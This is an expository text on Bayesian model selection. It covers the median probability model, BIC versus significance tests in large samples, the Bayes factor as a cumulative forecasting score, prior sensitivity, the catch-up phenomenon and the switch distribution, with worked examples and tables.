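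A variable's posterior inclusion probability is the total posterior probability of all the models that contain it. The median probability model consists of the variables for which this total is at least one half. Under certain conditions, the part of a submodel's expected loss that depends on the choice is

$$R=\sum_i \tilde\beta_i^{\,2}\,q_i\,(l_i-p_i)^2 ,$$

where $\tilde\beta_i$ is the posterior mean of variable $i$'s coefficient in the full model, $q_i$ is the average squared value of that variable in future cases, $p_i$ is its inclusion probability, and $l_i$ is 1 if the submodel contains the variable and 0 if it does not. The model average uses a fraction $p_i$ of each coefficient, but a single submodel must use all of it or none. Including the variable misses the average by $1-p_i$ and leaving it out misses by $p_i$, so it should go in when $p_i$ is at least one half. The size of the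 coefficient affects how much a mistake costs but not which choice is better.

The formula requires that the variables be uncorrelated in future cases. It also requires that dropping some variables leave the estimated coefficients of the others unchanged. This holds for uncorrelated data with flat priors on the coefficients or with suitable independent normal priors. The median probability model must also be on the list of candidates, which is guaranteed if the list contains every subset of the variables.

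The theorem also covers nested models, in which each candidate adds one variable to the previous one. In this case the variables may be correlated, provided that future cases resemble the observed ones and each model's posterior means are its ordinary least-squares estimates multiplied by a factor that is the same for every model. The median probability model is the one at which the posterior probabilities, added up from the smallest model, first reach a total of one half.

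The cutoff of one half also depends on how the chosen model will make its predictions. Dutta, Bogdan and Ghosh (2015), in *Model Selection and Multiple Testing*, describe a nested problem with uncorrelated variables in which the errors have variance 1, the nonzero coefficients have normal priors with variance $c$, and the analyst predicts with least-squares estimates. The model average shrinks each estimate by a factor of $c/(1+c)$, but the chosen model does not, so including a variable is expected to improve predictions only if its inclusion probability exceeds $(1+c)/(2c)$. If $c$ is 3, the cutoff is two thirds. If $c$ is 1 or less, the best choice is the smallest model.

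### An example with cement

Barbieri and Berger test the rule on Hald's cement data, which record the heat that 13 samples of cement gave off as they hardened, along with four variables describing their composition. They give the 16 possible submodels equal prior probabilities. The table lists the seven most probable. The last column shows how much each model's expected squared error, summed over the 13 samples, exceeds that of the model average.

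| Variables in the model | Posterior probability | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 27.5% | 8.19 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 19.1% | 0.18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 17.1% | 1.21 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 16.0% | 1.71 |
| 1, 4 | 10.8% | 29.73 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5.0% | 0.47 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 4.1% | 20.42 |

The inclusion probabilities of the four variables are 95%, 73%, 43% and 55%, so the median probability model contains variables 1, 2 and 4. It has the lowest expected loss of all 16 models. The most probable model ranks fifth, behind even the model with all four variables, which has a probability of only 5%. The reason is the same as for the three coins. The most probable model has two variables, but models with three or more have a combined probability of 61%, and most of them make similar predictions.

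The excess error of 8.19 is about 45 times 0.18, but this ratio overstates the practical difference for someone making predictions at a cement works. Spread over 13 samples, 8.19 comes to about 0.6 per prediction, and every model's predictions also include error due to noise. The example is still a fair test of the rule because the variables are highly correlated and the models are not nested, so no theorem guarantees that the median probability model will do best.

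The model with the lowest expected loss can also be one of the least probable. In an experiment on the yield of a chemical process, Barbieri and Berger compared a model containing three effects with three models that each left out one of them. Under one choice of prior, the smaller models had probabilities of 12%, 29% and 46%, and the full model had 13%. Each effect was missing from only one model, and no model had a probability as high as one half, so all three effects had inclusion probabilities above one half. The full model was therefore the median probability model. Its expected loss of 9.41 was the lowest, though only slightly below the next lowest, 10.03. Barbieri and Berger advise against the prior that produced these figures.

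### Correlated variables

The median probability model can fail badly when several variables carry the same information. Suppose five candidate models each contain a different one of five nearly identical variables, all excellent predictors, and a sixth contains no variables. The five good models share almost all the posterior probability, about 20% each. No variable's inclusion probability reaches one half, so the median probability model is the one with no variables, which predicts much worse than the others. The expected-loss criterion avoids this because the average prediction is close to the predictions of the five good models and far from those of the empty one.

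Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, studied how often correlation causes trouble in less extreme cases. With two variables and equal prior probabilities for the four possible models, they tried 6,025 combinations of sample size and correlations among the variables and the outcome. For each combination, they checked whether each rule picked the model with the lowest expected loss.

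| Correlation between the two variables, positive or negative | Median probability model is best | Most probable model is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.1% | 96.9% |
| 0.5 | 85.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.9 | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| All cases | 86.8% | 84.6% |

Both rules get worse as the correlation rises, but the gap between them is small, and they usually choose the same model. Where their expected losses differed, the median probability model did better in 162 cases and the most probable model in 44. These counts describe a grid of cases, which may not resemble the problems statisticians meet. When either rule failed, it nearly always chose a model with too few variables.

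With three variables, all correlated with one another at 0.9, the median probability model was best in 70.7% of cases and the most probable model in 62.8%. But the advantage in expected loss almost disappeared. The median probability model had the lower loss in 8.6% of cases and the higher loss in 7.5%. So I would treat the median probability model as an improvement on the most probable one that takes little extra computation, but I would compute the expected losses directly when the variables are strongly correlated and the list of models is short enough.

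Near-copies of a variable can also distort the prior probabilities. If a list contains ten copies of one variable and every submodel has the same prior probability, the prior probability that at least one copy belongs in the model is 99.9%. Barbieri and colleagues point out that the model average is optimal only for someone who believes the prior probabilities behind it. One remedy is to spread a single variable's prior probability over its copies, giving each of the ten a prior inclusion probability of about 6.7% so that the group has an even chance of inclusion. This corrects the average, but it makes each copy less likely to be selected under the median rule, which requires a single copy to reach a posterior inclusion probability of one half on its own.

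### The probabilities and the rule

If the prior probabilities express the analyst's beliefs and one of the candidates is true, the posterior probabilities need no correction. The 0.30 coin is the most likely to be the one in use, and the best forecast depends on the same posterior probabilities. But the most probable coin is not necessarily the best one to forecast with.

Barbieri and Berger think this mistake has given Bayesian model selection an undeserved bad reputation. In 1983 Ritei Shibata showed that the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) predicts worse than the Akaike information criterion (AIC) in problems such as fitting polynomials to a curve that is not a polynomial. BIC approximates a model's log marginal likelihood by subtracting a penalty for each parameter from the model's maximum log likelihood. Many readers concluded that Bayesian selection works only when the true model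 is on the list. Barbieri and Berger reply that BIC at best finds the most probable model, so Shibata's result is evidence only against choosing that model.

To test this, they simulated data from one of Shibata's curves, using nine combinations of sample size, noise and prior. Every candidate was wrong, so their theorem gave no guarantee. The median probability model had a lower average error than the most probable one in eight of the nine settings and tied in the ninth. With 30 observations and one of the priors, the median probability model's average error was 0.89, the most probable model's was 0.99 and BIC's was 1.14. With 2,000 observations, the first two differed by 0.01 or less. BIC did worst partly because they paired it with least-squares estimates, which were less accurate than the Bayesian ones.

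Dutta and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the same dispute. They suggest that anyone who uses a rule meant for finding the true model to make predictions, or a rule meant for prediction to find the true model, should give a new justification for doing so.

When one candidate is true, the two goals lead to the same choice as data accumulate. Aki Vehtari notes in his blog post *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* that San Martini and Spezzaferri's criterion eventually selects the true model, as the Bayes factor does. As the true model's probability approaches 1, the model average approaches that model, so the candidate nearest the average is the true one. Vehtari adds that in small samples, even if one of the models is true, relying on the model average can work less well than testing the models on held-out data.

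## Why evidence grows with sample size while the cost of error does not

If a simple model is only slightly false, the evidence against it grows without limit as the sample size increases, but the harm from forecasting with it stays the same, because each new forecast is off by the same small amount. Strong evidence against the model in a large sample therefore need not mean that it forecasts badly.

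### A mean of 0.01

Gelman and Rubin (1995), in *Avoiding Model Selection in Bayesian Social Research*, consider 100,000 observations from a normal distribution with variance 1, and ask whether its mean is zero. The observations average only 0.01, but the standard error is 0.0032, so the average lies 3.16 standard errors from zero. If the true mean were zero, an average at least this far away would occur with probability 0.0016 (the p-value), so a conventional test would reject a zero mean.

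Gelman and Rubin then work out the answer from BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, which Schwarz proposed in 1978. For a model $M$ with $d$ free parameters, fitted to $n$ observations,

$$\mathrm{BIC}(M)=-2\log p(D\mid\hat\theta,M)+d\log n ,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the best-fitting parameter value. Lower is better, and the difference between two models' BICs approximates twice the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them.

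The term $d\log n$ comes from averaging over the prior. Raftery (1995) derives it in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research* from the fact that in a large sample the likelihood is a narrow bell around $\hat\theta$. The bell's width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the share of the prior under it shrinks too, and each free parameter takes $\tfrac12\log n$ off the log marginal likelihood. BIC keeps this term and drops everything that does not grow with $n$, including the prior, so anyone can compute it from ordinary software output. The approximation is decent even for ten tosses of our coin. It gives a marginal likelihood for U of 0.267/√10, or 0.084, compared with the exact 0.091, and a Bayes factor for the fair coin of 1.39 instead of 1.29.

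In the example, freeing the mean raises twice the log-likelihood by 10, the square of 3.16, but BIC's penalty for the extra parameter is log 100,000, or 11.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a Bayes factor of 2.1 in favour of a zero mean and, at even prior odds, a probability of 0.68. BIC therefore makes a zero mean the more probable hypothesis, even though the test rejects it on the same data.

In the table, the observed average stays at 0.01 and only the number of observations changes. The last two columns give the expected KL loss per forecast, in nats, if the true mean is 0.01.

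| Observations | p-value for a zero mean | Probability of a zero mean from BIC | Loss from using zero | Loss from estimating the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.68 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |
| 1,000,000 | $1.5\times10^{-23}$ | $2\times10^{-19}$ | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 |

BIC begins to favor a nonzero mean at about 117,000 observations. By about 181,000, the odds against a zero mean reach 20 to 1, Kass and Raftery's threshold for strong evidence, and at a million they are about $5\times10^{18}$ to 1. A forecaster who uses zero anyway still loses only 0.00005 nats per forecast, which is half the square of the true mean, 0.01.

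The log Bayes factor adds up the evidence from every observation. Each observation contributes on average 0.00005 nats against zero, so a million contribute 50 nats, from which the BIC penalty subtracts only 6.9. A forecaster's loss comes from one forecast at a time, so it does not grow with the sample size. Someone who will make a million high-stakes forecasts may well care about 50 nats, but BIC includes neither the number of future forecasts nor the stakes.

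Estimating the mean also loses roughly $1/(2n)$ nats per forecast, because the estimate is never exactly right. At 10,000 observations this equals the loss from fixing the mean at zero. With fewer observations, the false model forecasts better on average than the model that contains the truth.

### What the 0.68 means

Gelman and Rubin think the figure of 0.68 is wrong, because the data contradict a zero mean. They point out that with any fairly diffuse prior on the mean, the 95% interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.016. They blame the prior that BIC implies, which they describe as a lump of probability at zero plus a uniform density over the whole real line. That density does not integrate to 1, so the Bayes factor is undefined, and they conclude that BIC does not approximate any exact Bayesian answer.

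Raftery had justified BIC with a different prior, a normal distribution centred on the estimate and containing as much information as one typical observation, and Bartels (1997) does the same in *Specification Uncertainty and Model Averaging*. A prior centred on the estimate uses the data twice, but in this example that hardly matters. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, chosen without looking at the data, the exact Bayes factor is 2.13, the same as BIC's. So Gelman and Rubin's claim is too strong here.

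That prior gives the mean less than a 2% chance of lying within 0.02 of zero, so it is a strange choice for a researcher who expects small effects. *A Critique of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* argues more generally that the Bayes factor implied by BIC may be far from the one that follows from a prior the researcher would accept.

The prior's lump of probability at zero matters more. Someone who gives a zero mean an even chance beforehand should end with a probability of 0.68 that the mean is zero. They should also forecast with zero, because under those beliefs it has about half the expected KL loss of forecasting with the estimated mean. Gelman and Rubin reply that realistic priors in social science have no such lump. Someone who agrees with them would take the mean to be small but not zero, and would only have to decide whether it is small enough to ignore.

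### Three thresholds for dropping a variable

Kadane and Dickey compare three rules for deciding whether to drop a variable from a regression. Each rule uses the sum of squares that the variable explains, which is the increase in the sum of squared errors when the variable is dropped. In the example, this is $n$ times the squared average, or 10 at 100,000 observations.

- The conventional F test keeps the variable if the sum of squares exceeds a threshold that is roughly constant in large samples.
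- A fixed threshold on the Bayes factor, with known variance, becomes a threshold on the sum of squares proportional to $\log n$.
- A forecaster who weighs squared prediction error against a fixed reward for simplicity, such as the cost of measuring the variable, has a threshold proportional to $n$. Dropping the variable raises the expected squared error by the sum of squares divided by $n$, and this increase has to exceed the reward.

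The table shows the smallest observed average at which each of the three rules would keep the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 as a free parameter. The test is at the 5% level, BIC stands in for the Bayes factor, and the reward for simplicity is 0.0025 units of squared error.

| Observations | 5% test | BIC | Fixed reward for simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.215 | 0.05 |
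| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

Under both the test and BIC, the smallest effect that leads to rejecting the simpler model shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, though a little more slowly under BIC. Kadane and Dickey argue that researchers nearly always know in advance that a simplified model is not exactly true, so with a large enough sample both rules are nearly certain to reject it. The reward for simplicity sets a minimum effect size that does not change with sample size. An analyst who uses it can prefer a simple model without contradiction, even knowing that it is false and that the posterior odds against it are enormous.

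This rule does badly in small samples. With 100 observations, it keeps an average of 0.06 even though the standard error is 0.1. Kadane and Dickey start from a flat prior, under which the best guess at a coefficient is its least-squares estimate, however noisy. Without a reward for simplicity, their method would never drop a variable, which Dennis Lindley called the paradox of Bayesian overfitting. Part of their explanation is that the flat prior is a reasonable approximation only when there are many more observations than variables. The rule is therefore most useful in large samples, where the test and the Bayes factor are too sensitive.

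Raftery presents the growth of the threshold with $\log n$ as an advantage. Textbooks advise researchers to use stricter significance levels in larger samples but do not say how much stricter, whereas BIC gives specific levels. Under BIC, the data favour one extra parameter only if the p-value is below about 0.053 with 50 observations, 0.009 with 1,000 and 0.0007 with 100,000. Below about 50 observations, BIC is more lenient than a test at the 5% level. Raftery also makes the zero-one loss argument that choosing the model the Bayes factor favours minimizes the total error rate if the simple hypothesis is true half the time.

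### Fathers and sons in 16 countries

Sociologists had been struggling with large samples for years when Raftery wrote his chapter. His leading example is a table of 113,556 men in 16 countries, which David Grusky and Robert Hauser analysed in 1984. It classifies the men by their own occupation and their father's, each as white-collar, blue-collar or farm. The quasi-symmetry model represents the theory that the pattern of movement between these classes is the same in every industrial country, although the amount of movement differs. The rival saturated model treats every country as a special case and reproduces every count exactly.

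Statisticians measure the misfit of such a model by its deviance, twice the gap between its log-likelihood and that of the saturated model. A model in which sons' occupations have nothing to do with their fathers' has a deviance of 42,970. Quasi-symmetry has a deviance of 150, so it explains 99.7% of the deviance, but it also has 16 fewer parameters than the saturated model. If it were true, a deviance of about 16 would be normal. The test therefore rejects it overwhelmingly. (Raftery gives the p-value as about $10^{-120}$. A deviance of 150 on 16 degrees of freedom actually gives about $10^{-23}$, which makes no difference to the argument.)

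Grusky and Hauser kept quasi-symmetry anyway, because it made theoretical sense and the errors in the counts were proportionally small. Raftery shows that BIC supports their choice. The saturated model's penalty for its 16 extra parameters is 16 × log 113,556, or 186, which exceeds the deviance by 36. At even prior odds, quasi-symmetry is more than 70 million times as probable as the saturated model. Sociologists often explain such cases by saying that a difference can be statistically significant without being substantively important. Raftery thinks this conflict usually results from badly calibrated p-values and rarely arises once they are calibrated correctly.

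But BIC's agreement with Grusky and Hauser depends on the sample size. If the table had covered more men, with the same proportions in every cell, the deviance would have grown linearly with the sample while the penalty hardly changed, and beyond about 144,000 men BIC would have favoured the saturated model. With ten times the original sample, the deviance would be 1,500 and the penalty 223. Yet the theory would describe social mobility just as well as before, and the misfit would still be 0.0007 nats per man.

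### Adequate for what?

Gelman and Rubin accept the choice of quasi-symmetry but object to the idea that BIC justifies it. Whether a false model is good enough depends on what people want it for, and BIC gives the answer as "a single probability statement that is blind to what those purposes are". For broad predictions about mobility, the misfit of quasi-symmetry is much smaller than the chance variation in the counts, so it does no harm. A sociologist who wants to know how particular countries depart from the common pattern needs a model that fits better. BIC is the same in both cases because the data and the two models are the same.

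They would rather report the quasi-symmetry results with the residuals, and use scientific judgement to decide whether the residuals are small relative to the effects of interest. More formally, one can simulate data sets from the fitted model and compare them with the real one, using measures of discrepancy that reflect the purpose of the analysis. It is then enough that quasi-symmetry explains most of what the saturated model explains, and nobody has to say it is the better model.

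Raftery replied in the same volume under the title "Model Selection is Unavoidable in Social Research". His original chapter already explains why. Theory seldom tells sociologists which control variables to include, so they choose by some method, and the usual methods are poor. Raftery repeated an experiment by the statistician David Freedman, using 100 rows of pure noise with one column as the outcome and 50 as explanatory variables. Keeping the 21 most promising variables and refitting the regression produced 14 "significant" effects at the 5% level. A BIC-based average over the best-supported models gave 44 of the 50 variables zero probability of an effect and the other six at most 73%.

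Gelman and Rubin reply that this experiment suits BIC perfectly because its coefficients really are zero. They doubt that any coefficient is zero in Raftery's other main example, a regression of crime rates in 47 American states on 15 variables. With 100,000 observations, they say, everyone would include all 15 variables.

When BIC favours a crude model over one with too many parameters, Raftery advises looking for a third model that achieves most of the larger model's improvement in fit with fewer parameters. Grusky and Hauser had found such a model, in which mobility varies with each country's industrialization, schooling, social democracy and inequality. Its BIC was −43, against −36 for quasi-symmetry. Raftery also warns that all the candidates may be bad, so checking the fit remains essential.

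Gelman (2016), in *Avoiding model selection in Bayesian social research*, a blog post named after the 1995 chapter, observes that researchers were using model selection for two unrelated problems. With small samples, they wanted to control noisy estimates. With large ones, they wanted to justify using a simple model that did not quite fit. A penalty for extra parameters makes sense for the first problem. On the second, Gelman and Rubin have the stronger argument. If a criterion accepts a model in smaller samples but rejects it at 144,000 men, when nothing else about the model has changed, then its acceptance cannot have been a judgement that the model was good enough.

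## The Bayes factor as a running forecasting score

In Gelman and Rubin's example, each observation adds, on average, about as much evidence against a mean of zero as a forecaster loses in score by using zero for one forecast. The two amounts agree because a log Bayes factor is the difference between two models' total forecasting scores. This identity is the strongest argument that Bayes factors measure predictive accuracy, and it doesn't require any of the models to be true.

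### Ten tosses, one at a time

Suppose a model has to forecast a series of observations one by one, learning from each before it forecasts the next. The probability of the whole series is the probability of the first observation, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid M)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},M).$$

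The left side is the log marginal likelihood. Each term on the right is the log score of a forecast that used only earlier data, and the first forecast used only the prior. Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) called this way of assessing statistical methods "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential".

Our coin landed heads 7 times in 10 tosses. Suppose the tails came on tosses 2, 5 and 9. Model F always forecasts a 50% chance of heads. Model U, which has a uniform prior, forecasts a chance of heads equal to (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

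| Toss | Result | U's chance of heads beforehand | U's log score | F's log score | Bayes factor for F so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Tails | 67% | −1.10 | −0.69 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Heads | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 1.50 |
| 4 | Heads | 60% | −0.51 | −0.69 | 1.25 |
| 5 | Tails | 67% | −1.10 | −0.69 | 1.88 |
| 6 | Heads | 57% | −0.56 | −0.69 | 1.64 |
| 7 | Heads | 63% | −0.47 | −0.69 | 1.31 |
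| 8 | Heads | 67% | −0.41 | −0.69 | 0.98 |
| 9 | Tails | 70% | −1.20 | −0.69 | 1.64 |
| 10 | Heads | 64% | −0.45 | −0.69 | 1.29 |

U's scores add up to −7.185 and F's to −6.931. The difference is 0.254, and $e^{0.254}$ is 1.29, the Bayes factor we found earlier by averaging over the prior.

If the same results had come in another order, U's forecasts would have been different but its total would still be −7.185. With most other scores, the total can depend on the order. For example, U's squared errors add up to 0.92 if three tosses land heads, heads, tails, but 0.94 if they land heads, tails, heads. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that within a broad class of scores only the log score gives the same total for every order.

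The total also measures how well a model compresses the data, since a code based on the model's forecasts needs about $-\log_2 p(D\mid M)$ bits. The ten tosses take 10 bits under F and 10.4 under U. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, builds a theory of model selection on this equivalence between compression and prediction. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) applies it to models that predict each symbol in a sequence from the symbols before it. There, the prior with the highest marginal likelihood is the one with the best one-step-ahead forecasts of the observed sequence.

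### What the total score guarantees

As Fong and Holmes note, the log marginal likelihood is still a forecasting score in the M-open case, when no candidate model is true. It can also score a forecaster who has no statistical model, such as a weather presenter, because it uses only the forecasts actually made. *Prequential Analysis* adds that, unlike in leave-one-out cross-validation, no two observations can each contribute to the other's forecast.

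Under this score, the total for Bayesian model averaging can fall short of the best model's by at most $-\log p(M_k)$, where $p(M_k)$ is that model's prior probability (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2011, *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*). This is because the probability that the average gives to the data is a sum over the models of prior probability times marginal likelihood, so it is at least as large as any one term. With two models at even prior odds, the shortfall is at most 0.69 nats over any number of forecasts, whatever the data are. For our ten tosses, the average scores −7.05, which is 0.12 below F's score.

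The marginal likelihood is therefore the right measure of a graded loss for someone who has to forecast every observation from the first onwards. The expected log Bayes factor is the difference between the KL divergences that the two models accumulate over those forecasts. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) adds up KL divergence in the same way for language models. An exact Bayesian who regards the order of the examples as irrelevant makes the same forecast in any order, but a language model may not. The paper proves that if the data come from the Bayesian reference process, the language model's expected excess loss equals its accumulated KL divergence, so sensitivity to order increases the expected loss only by as much as it increases that total.

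### Every size of held-out set

In cross-validation, the analyst fits a model to part of the data and scores its forecasts of the rest. The leave-$p$-out score, $S_p$, holds out $p$ of the $n$ observations, takes the average log score per held-out observation, and then averages this over every possible choice of the $p$. Fong and Holmes prove that

$$\log p(D\mid M)=\sum_{p=1}^{n}S_p .$$

The proof starts with a table that has one row for each of the $n!$ orderings of the data. Column $i$ holds the log score of the $i$th observation given those before it. Each row sums to the log marginal likelihood, so the column averages also sum to it. The average of column $i$ covers every training set of $i-1$ observations and every choice of the next one, so it is the leave-$p$-out score for $p=n-i+1$.

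We can check this with three tosses, two of them heads. Under U, the leave-three-out score is −0.693, because every forecast comes from the prior. The leave-two-out score is −0.868 and the leave-one-out score is −0.924. The three scores add up to −2.485, which is the log of 1/12, the probability of the sequence under U.

*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) explains the theorem as cross-validation in which the analyst picks the number of held-out observations uniformly at random. In a related result, *On Masked Pre-training and the Marginal Likelihood* (2023) proves that masked pre-training, in which a neural network learns by filling in hidden parts of its training examples, implicitly maximizes a marginal likelihood. The paper offers this as the reason the trained networks generalize well.

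So the marginal likelihood is an out-of-sample score, but it gives the same weight to every size of training set. With 100 observations, ten of the 100 terms come from forecasts based on nine observations or fewer. Someone who has all 100 observations and wants to forecast the next one has little reason to care how well the model forecasts from four. The last term, $S_n$, uses no training data, so it scores only the prior.

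### The cost of a vague prior

Suppose 100 observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 have an average of 0.3, three standard errors from zero. One model fixes the mean at zero. The other gives the mean a normal prior, centred on zero with standard deviation $\tau$. The Bayes factor for the second model is

$$B=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n\tau^2}}\exp\left(\frac{n\bar y^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n\tau^2}{1+n\tau^2}\right),$$

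where $\bar y$ is the average of the $n$ observations.

| | Prior standard deviation 1 | Prior standard deviation 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor for a nonzero mean | 8.6 | 0.090 |
| Estimated mean | 0.297 | 0.300 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.0995 | 0.1000 |
| Standard deviation of the next forecast | 1.005 | 1.005 |

Widening the prior turns odds of 8.6 to 1 for a nonzero mean into odds of 11 to 1 against it. The forecast for the next observation shifts by 0.003, and the KL divergence between the two forecasts is about 0.000004 nats.

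Nearly all of the difference comes from the first forecast. Suppose the first observation was 0.3. The model with the narrow prior gave it a density of 0.28, while the model with the wide prior, whose forecast was spread over hundreds of units, gave it 0.004. That forecast accounts for 4.2 of the 4.6 nats between the two models. After a few observations they forecast almost identically, so the model with the wide prior never makes up the loss. Once the prior is wide, each further doubling of its width halves the Bayes factor, so an analyst can make the evidence for zero as strong as they like by widening the prior. This is one form of Lindley's paradox.

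Fong and Holmes show the same effect in a regression. They simulated 100 points around a straight line with a slope of 0.5 and compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic under three priors for the slope and the quadratic coefficient. The table shows the results for the two widest priors, with standard deviations of 1 and 100. They also computed a score that starts only after the model has trained on 10% of the data, and scaled it up to 100 observations.

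| Model | Log marginal likelihood, prior s.d. 1 | Log marginal likelihood, prior s.d. 100 | Score after training, prior s.d. 1 | Score after training, prior s.d. 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −158.8 | −158.8 | −153.8 | −153.8 |
| Straight line | −156.3 | −160.8 | −150.8 | −150.9 |
| Quadratic | −157.8 | −166.9 | −151.9 | −152.3 |

With a standard deviation of 1, the Bayes factor favours the straight line over the constant by 13 to 1. With a standard deviation of 100, it favours the constant by 7 to 1. The scores after training favour the straight line in both cases. Fong and Holmes recommend training on 10% or 50% of the data before scoring begins. The resulting score closely resembles the intrinsic Bayes factor that James Berger and Luis Pericchi proposed in 1996 for priors that do not integrate to 1.

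The same thing happens with real data. Fong and Holmes tested whether a measure of family history helps to predict diabetes in 332 people. Under one prior, the Bayes factor was 2.9 in favour of including it, which they call strong evidence, although it falls well short of strong on Kass and Raftery's scale. Making the prior variance ten times larger reduced the Bayes factor to about 1, but the posterior distribution of the coefficient looked the same. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (2025) used much vaguer priors in a reanalysis of exoplanet data. The posteriors were again largely identical, but the Bayes factor dropped steeply, to 9.89.

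Defenders of Bayes factors reply that a score should behave this way, because a vague prior makes vague predictions and a model that precisely predicts what then happens deserves more credit. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes different priors as different hypotheses, each with its own theoretical commitments. For example, early in the twentieth century, astronomers could explain the irregularities in Mercury's orbit by an undiscovered planet, orbital debris, a change to Newton's law or general relativity. General relativity has a much higher marginal likelihood because, unlike the other three, it could not have accommodated many other orbits.

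The reply is convincing when the prior represents a theory's predictions. But many analysts choose a wide prior only to keep it from influencing their estimates, without noticing that it implies a strong claim. With a standard deviation of 100, the prior in our example gives the mean a 92% chance of being more than 10 units from zero. Hardly anyone who expects an effect of about 0.3 believes that. The usual safeguard is a sensitivity analysis, which recomputes the Bayes factor over a range of priors. Here the Bayes factor favours a nonzero mean for prior standard deviations between 1 and 9 and a zero mean for wider priors, so the analyst's conclusion depends on whether a standard deviation above 9 is plausible.

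### The catch-up phenomenon

Even with a sensible prior, a model forecasts badly at first if it has many parameters to learn. Van Erven and colleagues showed how long this can affect the Bayes factor by having two models predict *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* character by character. The first-order model bases each forecast on the previous character and the second-order model on the previous two. The book uses 84 symbols, which gives the first model 6,972 parameters and the second 585,648. Both had uniform priors.

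Over the first 26,000 characters, the first-order model built up a lead of 7,200 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats), which is a Bayes factor of $2^{7200}$ to 1 in its favour. The second-order model forecast better from then on, but it did not close the gap until about character 58,000. Anyone who followed the Bayes factor over those 32,000 characters would have used the worse model and lost an average of 0.225 bits per character. Model averaging did not help, because nearly all the weight was on the first-order model.

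If we plot the lead against the number of characters, the Bayes factor depends on the height of the curve, but we should choose a model for the next character by the slope. Van Erven and colleagues call the delay the catch-up phenomenon. They chose two crude models to make it easy to see, and much better models of English text exist. The first version of the paper, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), has the same kind of curve for *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, where the simpler model's lead reached about 40,000 bits at character 100,000 and lasted until about character 310,000.

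The delay also occurs when the richer model contains the truth and has only one extra parameter, as in the example with a true mean of 0.01, but the loss is much smaller. The false model's lead peaks at about 4 nats, so continuing to use it from the peak until BIC favors the richer model, some 107,000 forecasts later, loses about 4 nats in total.

A Bayesian who really believed the priors would think the *Dorian Gray* curve practically impossible. If the data come from the model average $p$, then for any rival forecaster $q$ the average value of $q(D)/p(D)$ is at most 1, so the probability that the rival finishes $k$ or more bits ahead is at most $2^{-k}$. Van Erven and colleagues built a rival that finished about 40,000 bits ahead. Some Bayesians told them that this was "garbage in, garbage out" and that the right response was to find better models and priors. Van Erven and colleagues agree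 that one should use better models when one has them, but they reply that correct priors may be impossible to obtain and that people with little time often have to make the best of the models they have.

The switch distribution differs from ordinary model averaging only in its prior. Model averaging assumes that a single model is best at every sample size. The switch distribution also gives some prior probability to forecasters that switch between models, any number of times, as observations accumulate. In one version of the prior, the probability of never switching is one half, and each additional switch halves the probability again. Early switches are more probable than late ones.

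For *Alice*, the ideal forecaster would switch from the first-order to the second-order model after character 26,000, and by character 58,000 it would be 7,200 bits ahead of both models. This prior gives that forecaster a probability of about 1 in 11 billion, so by the same argument as for model averaging, the switch distribution can be at most 33 bits behind it. The prior also gives a probability of one half to never switching, so the switch distribution can never fall more than 1 bit behind ordinary averaging. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of observations times the number of models, much as for AIC and BIC.

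Under fairly weak conditions, the switch distribution also keeps a main attraction of Bayes factors by eventually selecting the true model if one is on the list. Van Erven and colleagues prove that in a wide range of problems where no model is true, the switch distribution's accumulated loss grows at the best possible rate. Yang showed in 2005, however, that when one of the models is true, no method can both reliably find it and achieve the best possible worst-case rate for the loss on the next forecast alone. Van der Pas and Grünwald, in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, show that for two nested models the switch criterion comes close, missing the best rate by a factor of only $\log\log n$.

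### Neural networks and the conditional marginal likelihood

Machine-learning researchers had a similar argument about neural networks. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) revived the early-1990s idea of choosing a network's design by its marginal likelihood, computed from the training data alone. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues replied in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) that how probable the training data were under the prior is a different question from how well the trained model will predict new data. They object to using the marginal likelihood to answer the second question. They don't consider its sensitivity to the prior a flaw, since it is supposed to evaluate the prior.

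One of their examples shows the catch-up phenomenon in a small regression. They generated 100 noisy points from a curve made of sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies, and compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only the first three. Every coefficient in both models had a normal prior with standard deviation 1. The log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger, so the Bayes factor was 65 billion to 1 in favour of the smaller model, even though it could not reproduce the curve. With more than 50 points, the larger model forecast better, but the marginal likelihood was higher for the smaller one until there were 297 points.

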